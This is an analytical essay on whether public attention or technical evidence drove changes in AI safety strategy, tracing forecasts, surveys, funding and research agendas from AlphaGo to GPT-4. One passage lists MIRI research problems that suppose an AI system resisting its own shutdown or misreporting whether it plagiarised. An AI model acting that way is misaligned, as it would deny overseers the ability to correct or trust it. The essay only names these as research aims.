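# Public Attention and Technical Evidence as Causes of Change in AI Safety Strategy

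## Five AI systems and what a change of strategy means

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as systems acting against their developers' intentions or helping people cause mass harm. The field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders, laboratory teams and advocates who do this work. Five AI systems serve as reference points in its recent history: AlphaGo, GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The first three were already strong evidence of progress, but the field's largest public campaigns and the most serious engagement by governments came in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. One explanation is that strategy follows public attention more than technical results. Another is that the results only became strong enough to justify a change in strategy around that time.

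### The five systems

AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in Seoul. It had already beaten the European champion 5–0 in October 2015, a feat that people had thought at least a decade away. Go has far too many positions for a program to search them all, and it is hard to tell who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described how AlphaGo dealt with both problems. One neural network proposes moves, another estimates how good a position is, and a search through possible continuations uses both. The networks learned from the games of human experts and then from self-play. People outside DeepMind could watch the Seoul match but could not use the program.

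OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that, surprisingly, this training alone also gave the model some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent, compared with a previous record of 63.7 percent and human scores above 92 percent. Its summaries and translations remained far behind those of specialised systems. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released a much smaller version first and larger ones in stages. Six months after the announcement, it still planned to wait a few more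 months before releasing the full model.

GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model of that size could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. The last score was as good as that of the best systems trained for the task under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. OpenAI widened access slowly, starting in June 2020 with a private test to which developers had to apply (OpenAI, 2020). It removed the waiting list in November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using its platform (OpenAI,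 2021).

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, on a public website free of charge. Little in it was technically new. OpenAI (2022) explained that it had started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year, and had used nearly the same method as for an earlier model, InstructGPT. Trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored well with the second model. According to an account of the launch quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the chatbot reached a million users within five days.

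OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, during what Guzman's *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (2023) called a "heated and fast-moving competition" among technology companies. The model accepted both images and text as input. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware and training data, but explains how the company forecast its final error in predicting text. OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. L is the error, C is the computing power, a and b are constants fitted to the small models, and c is the error that no amount of computing would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, and it proved accurate. At launch, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the text version up to a limit, while OpenAI asked developers to join a waiting list and withheld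 image input.

### The field in 2016 and in 2023

In 2016 a few dozen people worked in the field. Some were at four nonprofits and university institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley studied the mathematics of idealised agents, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute ran conferences and gave grants, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI was new that year. A few more people worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain.

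By 2022 about 400 people worked on AI safety, about 300 of them in technical research and 100 in policy and related work. These figures are rough because they rest on guesses about each organisation's staff numbers, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had a large safety programme, and newer groups such as Redwood Research, ARC Evals and Apollo Research worked directly on language models. Late in 2023 the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes, and some of the officials the field had been trying to persuade now employed people from it.

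Growth on this scale complicates the claim that the field changed its strategy. Most of the people in the field in 2023 had not been there in 2016, so its work could have changed because new members had different interests and training, even if nobody who was there at the start had changed their approach.

### Four kinds of change

A strategy shift is a lasting change in what an organisation works on, asks for, funds or says in public. A change of opinion alone does not count. A researcher who comes to expect advanced AI sooner has changed her timelines (forecasts of when it will arrive), but her institute's strategy changes only if it then hires for different work or makes different demands.

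Research agendas are the problems that teams choose to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how machine-learning systems can fail, is an example, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists it as a landmark. Agendas are visible in publications and hiring.

Public advocacy covers what organisations say to people outside the field and what they ask those people to do. It existed well before ChatGPT. Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports 36 more AI safety events than in the year before and an online audience of over two million for its material on existential risk. The amount of advocacy is easier to measure than its content, but the content may matter more, since advocacy includes both a lecture on future risks and an open letter demanding a halt to training.

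Funding includes grants, company budgets and public money. Spending is easy to measure, but it can rise with little change in the work. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that in 2016 several key researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries were higher. These moves raised total spending significantly but perhaps had a smaller effect on output.

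Engagement with government covers both the advice the field offers and what officials do in response. Writing about policy does not count by itself. In December 2016 Bostrom and two colleagues released a working paper on how to govern machine superintelligence, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists among the year's work. That counts as a change in research, whether or not any official read the paper. OpenAI came closer to engagement when it announced GPT-2, because it urged governments to expand or start programmes to monitor AI's effects on society and measure progress in its capabilities.

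### Technical evidence and public attention

Technical evidence is information about what AI systems can do. It comes from papers, benchmark results, scaling trends and direct tests. One measure is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated US bar exam, and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10 percent. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez that used more representative comparison groups. It placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts, GPT-4 was at the 15th percentile of attorneys. OpenAI's percentile figure therefore greatly overstated how well GPT-4 did compared with lawyers. It is less misleading as a comparison between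 the two models, because OpenAI gave GPT-4 298 points out of 400 and GPT-3.5 213, and that gap does not depend on which people sat the exam.

Public attention, or salience, is how prominent an issue is for the public, the press and politicians. Observable measures include the volume of web searches for "artificial intelligence", press coverage, polls and mentions in legislatures. Search volume shows that people are curious about AI but is little evidence of whether they worry about it or want a law. The number of people using a product is a separate quantity, though it often rises along with searches.

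### The puzzle

The table compares the five systems on the four kinds of change. Each cell covers the year or two after a system's release, and "disputed" marks a change that may be due more to something other than the system in that row.

| System | Research agendas | Public advocacy | Funding | Engagement with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (March 2016) | New work on failures of machine-learning systems (disputed) | More events and outreach, no mass campaign | A major funder makes AI safety a focus (disputed) | US officials study AI (disputed) |
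| GPT-2 (February 2019) | New work on when to publish models | Debate mainly among researchers | No clear change | OpenAI asks governments to monitor AI; little visible response |
| GPT-3 (mid-2020) | More work on large language models (disputed) | Little change | Growth (disputed) | Little change |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | More testing for dangerous abilities (disputed) | Large change (disputed) | Growth in some areas (disputed) | Large change (disputed) |
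| GPT-4 (March 2023) | More testing for dangerous abilities (disputed) | Large change (disputed) | Growth in some areas (disputed) | Large change (disputed) |

The advocacy and government columns show little until the last two rows. The research column shows more in the earlier rows, and funding is somewhere in between. So the claim that strategy did not change until ChatGPT has some support for advocacy and government, but much less for research and funding.

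The disputes differ from row to row. *Timeline of AI safety* places three events in 2016: the funder Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area, the publication of *Concrete Problems*, and the Obama administration's efforts to understand AI. AlphaGo's victory came in the same year, but that is weak evidence that it caused them, and the field was already growing. For GPT-3, the rival explanation is earlier technical evidence. Brown and colleagues cited work in which the error of language models fell along a smooth trend as the models grew, so a researcher could have turned to language models because of that trend, before GPT-3 existed. Funding after ChatGPT's launch was also affected by the collapse that month of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had been a large new donor to AI safety.

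### Why the timing does not settle the cause

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out 104 days apart. An organisation that changed its public position in May 2023 had seen both, so we cannot tell from the date of its decision which of them mattered. ChatGPT had brought the larger jump in attention, while GPT-4 had shown a clear jump in test scores. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than that model. The letter looks like a response to technical evidence, though it might have found far fewer signatories without ChatGPT, which had by then been famous for almost four months.

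The releases were also connected. OpenAI spent six months refining GPT-4 before its launch, drawing on lessons from ChatGPT. GPT-4 must therefore have existed in some form by about September 2022, before the public had heard of ChatGPT. People inside the company received the two pieces of evidence in a different order from everyone else, which a list of release dates doesn't show.

Attention and capability also rose together, so their effects would be hard to separate statistically. Better models attract users and press coverage, and they also give safety researchers a direct reason to act. This makes them a confounder (a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect). But attention can also be one of the steps by which capability leads to action. For example, a minister might read about a chatbot in the newspaper, try it, and learn first hand what it can do. Whether to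 credit the evidence or the attention for what the minister does next depends partly on what would have happened if the model had been just as capable but nobody had written about it.

Steady evidence can also produce a sudden change in strategy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation will change its strategy only once it thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to arrive within twenty years. It starts with odds of 1 to 20, and each of the five systems doubles them. The odds rise to 1 to 10 after AlphaGo, 1 to 5 after GPT-2, 2 to 5 after GPT-3, 4 to 5 after ChatGPT and 8 to 5 after GPT-4. The foundation therefore acts only in 2023, although every system changed its odds by the same factor and media coverage played no part. A change can also appear long after the evidence that prompted it, because recruiting a team or setting up a grant programme can take a year or more. A decision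 prompted by GPT-3 may become visible only after ChatGPT.

Five systems are too few for a statistical test, so the better evidence is who changed strategy and when. Researchers who read the papers had the results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by mid-2020, while most officials and voters first encountered such a model in the winter of 2022–23. If technical evidence was the main cause, the researchers should have changed strategy years before the officials. If public attention was the main cause, many people who already knew the results should not have acted on them until 2023.

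## How each system changed forecasts of advanced AI

A technical result can change researchers' plans only after they notice it and decide it matters. Forecasts are a good record of that step because they are dated and numerical, and forecasters often gave their reasons. If technical evidence drives changes in AI safety strategy, forecasts should have changed when AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out, well before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

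### AlphaGo as a sign of short timelines

In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion 5–0. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about advanced AI for more than a decade, wrote on Facebook that the win was a sign that little time remained. He said that people sometimes asked him for such signs, and that nonprofessionals were too easily alarmed. He did not count Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov or driverless cars as signs.

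AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that progress in AI does not always follow a smooth curve. The program also played partly as people do. Human masters learn to judge a Go position by intuition, and AlphaGo's networks could match the best older programs without searching ahead. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that human intelligence is not that complicated and that existing algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations. He did not claim that deep learning alone would lead to advanced AI. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to program.

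In *AlphaGo*, a thread about the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field debate, one commenter objected that someone could have made the same argument when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess. Back then, search through large sets of possibilities seemed to be the foundation of intelligence. Board games are also a small part of human thinking. People can learn from a single example, from weak feedback and in changing surroundings, which no neural network of 2016 could do without heavy engineering for each task. A defender of the argument answered that the same brain circuits handle vision and most other thinking, so a method that had mastered both vision and Go might soon master the rest. The first commenter replied that a laptop also runs both spreadsheets and video games on the same circuits.

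Later systems partly supported both sides. GPT-3 could pick up a task from one example in its prompt, and the sceptic had doubted that scale alone would produce such an ability. But GPT-3 learned by predicting text, which has little to do with self-play in a game with fixed rules. Yudkowsky attached no year or probability to his reaction, so nobody can measure how far AlphaGo moved his forecast. He wrote that the lesson about smooth trends had already been obvious to him, so his forecast may not have moved much. He welcomed AlphaGo as evidence more people could interpret.

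### Researchers' surveys and Cotra's 2020 estimate

Machine-learning researchers as a group showed no sign of alarm. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 352 experts, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of it by about 2061. The survey took place after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, so it cannot show whether the match changed anyone's forecast. Another team asked a similar question in 2019, after GPT-2, and got 2060. That team also resurveyed some of the 2016 participants, whose combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*.

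OpenAI's staff voted every year on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people in every area) would arrive. In February 2020, before GPT-3 was released, the journalist Karen Hao reported that half of them expected it within 15 years. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quotes her report.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of the period. She did most of the work between May 2019, three months after GPT-2, and July 2020, about a month after GPT-3. The forecast was about transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. She meant economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

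Her method estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. She started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, assumed a model of a related size, and used the scaling trends of existing networks to work out how much data the model would need. Training becomes affordable in the first year y in which

S(y) × H(y) ≥ R(y).

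*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates, for each year, the most anyone would spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much computation advanced AI would require with that year's algorithms. The last quantity is very uncertain, so the report gives a spread of dates, with a median of about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's median as 2090 under her more conservative assumptions and 2040 under her more aggressive ones. When she released the draft in September 2020, Cotra asked people not to share its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

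Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI earlier. He had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to *Biological Anchors*. Other LessWrong users were closer to Cotra. Their combined forecast on 1 September 2020 had a median of June 2047, *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) reports. None of these forecasts has a matching one from before GPT-2, so they show what attentive people believed after GPT-3 but not how much it had changed their views.

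### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event and revise the forecast later. It combines these forecasts into a community prediction. Two of its questions cover most of the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4. People often confuse them, although their community predictions have sometimes differed by a decade or more.

The easier question opened on 18 January 2020 and asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. According to Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system must meet four conditions:

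- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

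The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so a bundle of separate programs does not count.

Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020, about three months after the GPT-3 paper. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges actively try to expose it as a machine using text, images and audio. It must also average 90 percent on MMLU, with no subject below 75 percent, and solve 90 percent of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt. Finally, it must have robotic skills good enough to assemble a detailed model car.

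The table gives the community's median date on each question. A dash marks a date for which only one series has a figure here.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| Early July 2022 | March 2029 | – |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
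| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |

The Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved 18 years earlier during the months when GPT-3 came out. Only about 20 people had forecast at the start, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, so a few newcomers could have caused much of the change. By October 2021, the forecast had moved back 15 years later, to 2047. One user later guessed that forecasters had grown tired of waiting for GPT-4. Nothing published in 2021 clearly showed that progress had slowed, so the later date is hard to explain as a response to technical evidence.

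The median fell most sharply in April 2022, when it dropped to 2033 in roughly a week after about a year in the 2040s. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who linked the drop to three announcements. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. Google presented PaLM, a very large language model, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide computing power better between a model's size and its training data. The public could not use PaLM or Chinchilla, so this looks like a clear case of papers changing forecasts.

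Alexander was less sure. Early that month Yudkowsky had written that he now expected AI to kill everyone relatively soon, and many LessWrong readers were panicking. Alexander feared an information cascade, in which people copy one another's alarm and mistake it for independent evidence. The number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354 in a month. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and by one user's rule of thumb, it takes about √n new forecasts to move a question with n forecasters. For 284 forecasters that is about 17, and 70 had joined. Some of the drop could therefore have come from new forecasters with shorter timelines rather than from existing forecasters changing their minds. Attention may have moved the forecast, but it would have been attention within a small, well-informed community, not in the press.

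The fall in the median forecast for weakly general AI lasted, which is evidence against a passing panic. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that the median was 2028 by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. It had moved 19 years closer in twelve months. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reports that it was a little over two years away on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together therefore moved the median perhaps three years earlier.

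By contrast, the median forecast for general AI moved from 2040 to about 2033 over the same five months. A change of seven years is not unusual for this question. Its median had moved from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, with no new system to explain the change. This time, however, the median stayed near its new date. It was October 2031 when The Decoder reported on it later in 2023, and July 2032 once 1,741 people had forecast. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had no robotic skills, so forecasters must have revised their view of AI progress in general.

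### Cotra's revision in August 2022

Three months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Two years earlier she had put the chance by 2036 at 15 percent, so her odds for that date roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65.

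She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, with new AI systems low on the list. First, she had changed her view of what transformative AI required. In 2020 she had imagined a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it enough to automate most of the work in AI research itself, because the faster progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Such systems would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training them could cost less. She also thought it more likely that a much larger language model would suffice, and she expected commercial success to bring more money into research.

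Evidence from the AI systems came further down her list. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and results on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts. The last item corrected her assumption about hardware, since a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had thought. Her report projected that this amount would double every two and a half years, so the error was equivalent to about eight years of hardware progress.

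The Chinchilla paper instead pushed her toward longer timelines. She had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and the paper implied that a model of that size needs more data than she had thought. One reader objected that a way to reach the same performance with less compute can only bring advanced AI closer. Each inference is valid under its own assumption, since she held the model's size fixed and the reader held the required performance fixed. Alexander had named the same paper as a cause of the fall on Metaculus.

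Cotra was also surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models, for example as personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or as coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. ChatGPT would soon remove much of this reason for caution, but she had already revised her forecast by then, and the revision had not been prompted by a popular product.

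She acknowledged the social pressures on her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise slowly. Most of her friends had short timelines, and over two years she had often heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. That month's change matched a wider shift. In April, Gaensbauer (2022) had estimated in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* that several hundred people in the effective altruism movement were coming to expect advanced AI much sooner, and noted that they almost never gave figures.

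The new forecast had little practical effect at first. Cotra thought it justified spending more on AI risk, but Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more and lacked people to find and assess grants. She expected mainly to change how she talked, by being "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting.

### Superforecasters

Some forecasters with the same evidence in 2022 expected advanced AI later than Metaculus users did. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. For four months, they debated the questions in teams and wrote down their reasons. One question concerned an AI system harder to build than Metaculus's weakly general AI but easier than its general AI. When forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters'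 median forecast for this system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Metaculus users expected general AI, the harder system, in 2040.

In their team summaries, as Hadshar describes them, the superforecasters weighed impressive recent progress and scaling trends against the chance that scaling would stop working or run out of data, the difficulty of generalising to new tasks, and the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI. Some thought that Metaculus users were too optimistic about AI.

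The superforecasters also had a poor record on short-term AI progress. In mid-2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 57 percent on MMLU, and the best model reached 68. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, they expected about 13 percent, and the best model reached 50. A 2023 article in Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, recounts the contest and adds that Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH. His next predictions, made in mid-2022, were much better. He had adjusted to the benchmark results months before ChatGPT was released, while superforecasters in the tournament continued to underestimate progress.

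### Expert surveys before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of researchers twice, and by chance the two rounds came before and after ChatGPT's release. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022 and used almost the same questions as the original. It had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The next round, in autumn 2023, covered six conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents.

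The combined forecast in 2022 was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060, within a year or two of the 2016 forecast, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out in between. In 2023, little more than a year later, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but those dates were 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The gap between the two wordings is so large that no single year deserves much trust. Still, both dates became much earlier between two surveys with similar questions, though the wider sample in 2023 may account for some of the change.

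Researchers' answers about specific tasks suggest that many had not kept up with what existing systems could do. The 2016 panel was about right on when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay. The 2022 panel answered two years after GPT-3's release and still expected this to take years, but ChatGPT did it within months. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, and that a year later they said 2025. Codex had been writing short programs since 2021.

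One explanation is that most researchers were not interested. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", though it won a Best Paper award within the year. Gwern thought that the overwhelming majority of deep-learning researchers still did not care about scaling in 2022. Many people judged AI by free translation tools and automatic captions, which were far behind the best laboratory models. Gwern had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, and so had a stake in this explanation, but the survey answers are consistent with it.

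### What the late movers had missed

ChatGPT changed the views of Matthew Barnett, a researcher who builds models of AI timelines, and he explained why. A reader asked him whether ChatGPT was real progress over GPT-3 or only exposed abilities that a skilled user could already have found. Barnett said it had shown him that GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought. He had tried several versions of GPT-3, but he had never been good at writing prompts and had often got incoherent or superficial dialogue. He called ChatGPT a stronger reason to revise his view than almost anything else he had seen from a language model.

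Barnett knew the literature and had access to the models, but he had no easy way to find out what they could do. Further training had probably made ChatGPT more reliable than earlier models as well as easier to use. Another reader had given an earlier model, text-davinci-002, a puzzle in which two people throw rocks at the same window, and asked whether it would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. The model gave nonsense about half the time, while ChatGPT handled such questions well. When someone else later tried several related models on similar puzzles, the results were mixed. A third reader, who had already expected advanced AI between 2032 and 2042, did not shorten that forecast but became more worried about the risk.

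GPT-4 was new evidence. Cotra spoke to many academics who had already used ChatGPT and were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023 had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it is impossible to tell from the survey whether they were reacting to GPT-4 or had discovered GPT-3's abilities late. Their mistakes about essays and Python suggest that late discovery explains much of the change in their forecasts, though probably not all of it.

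When people changed their forecasts therefore depended less on their access to evidence than on how closely they followed it. Metaculus users, Cotra and many effective altruists had changed theirs by the summer of 2022 because of papers, benchmarks and their own arguments. Most machine-learning researchers could have read the same papers, but changed their forecasts only after ChatGPT became famous and GPT-4 came out. The superforecasters were an exception, because they had studied the question and remained unconvinced.

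Forecast timelines have continued to shorten since then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

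## How research and staffing changed before ChatGPT

Moving half a team to a new problem or leaving a job to start an institute takes much more commitment than changing a forecast, so these decisions are a better test of whether people acted on AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Research and staffing changes of this kind followed all three systems. Some organisations explained at the time why they were changing course. For others, including the best-known new organisations of 2021, the evidence of a link to a particular system is mostly timing.

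### AlphaGo and MIRI's research plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a research agenda on idealised agents, which it called "agent foundations". In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, it announced a second agenda, on machine learning (MIRI, 2016). Three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year studying what would follow if AGI came from techniques similar to those already in use.

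"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" covers eight problems. One was how a classifier could notice that its training data do not settle a case. If every training picture with a tank had a cloudy sky and every picture without one was sunny, the classifier should ask for help with a picture of a tank in sunshine. Another was how to train a story-writing system to report truthfully whether it has plagiarised its stories. A third was how to build a system with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

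MIRI said it adopted the new agenda because several years of progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general. It did not mention AlphaGo. It also noted that interest in safe AI had grown and that work closer to mainstream machine learning would make collaboration easier. In August MIRI called the split between the two agendas the biggest update to its research plans. But in an online Q&A in October, its director, Nate Soares, said he did not think the strategy had changed much, and he attributed the new agenda to new researchers with their own views. Jessica Taylor, who led the agenda, added that if AGI came soon there would be less safety research before it, so work suited to that case was more neglected.

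In spring 2017, MIRI's senior staff reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that they now thought short timelines more likely. One of their four main reasons involved AlphaGo, which had needed no large conceptual advance. Existing techniques, with a great deal of computing power, had met surprisingly few obstacles on a task as hard as professional Go. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival people at other tasks. The other three reasons were that AI research was attracting more talent and funding, more scholars took AGI seriously, and the groups pursuing it looked more profitable. These are also forms of attention, though among scientists and investors, and MIRI treated them as evidence about the speed of progress.

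On average, MIRI's research staff gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they still thought it quite possible that AGI would take longer. The change in forecast affected their work. MIRI planned to keep a new line of exploratory research private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up AGI. Soares handed over some management and communications work to spend more time on research.

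MIRI also narrowed its outreach to a few groups, chiefly OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. It reasoned that if AGI was near, few important new groups would have time to appear, so relations with the existing ones mattered more. It had already cut back its outreach to AI researchers in general after the 2016 paper on concrete safety problems, preferring to work more closely with people it knew at the leading laboratories. Technical progress thus led MIRI to speak to fewer people outside the organization. The change lasted, and Soares did not write that the 2017 research push had "largely failed" until December 2020. MIRI quoted that verdict in 2024, by which time it had turned to public advocacy.

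### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI risk in 2016

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in the same year. According to its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, one programme officer, Daniel Dewey, would work on the issue full time, and two senior colleagues would give it much of their time.

One of those two, Holden Karnofsky, set out the reasoning in May 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He relied heavily on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about how many basic problems in AI remained unsolved. There seemed to be few, and deep learning might solve several of them. Karnofsky gave AlphaGo as one of four examples of recent progress, but called it "debatable" whether its success should have surprised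 anyone, given the money and hardware behind it. Image recognition was a clearer example. The error rate of the best system in a standard contest had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human.

Karnofsky wrote that without the 20-year estimate, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority. He had changed his mind about timelines during 2015, before DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player for the first time.

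In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016, Karnofsky explained how his view of AI risk had changed. For years he had taken the silence of AI experts as a sign that they had good arguments against worrying. When Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead it drew a great deal of praise, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and none of the criticism seemed compelling to Karnofsky. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 confirmed his impression that the experts had no hidden counterarguments. He also learned more about deep learning, but he ranked this below the conference and the reaction to the book as a reason for changing his mind.

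Both attention and evidence shaped this decision. The main cause was a form of attention, since Karnofsky was responding to how people received a book. But he treated their reaction as evidence about whether the argument was sound, and specialists' reactions mattered most. Publicity also made him hesitate. Elon Musk had given money to the field and many people had signed an open letter, so Karnofsky wondered whether AI risk was still neglected enough to need his help.

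### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI named GPT-2 as its reason for changing how it published research. In February 2019 it released a version with 117 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size, and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped a delay would give them time to discuss the consequences first. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment.

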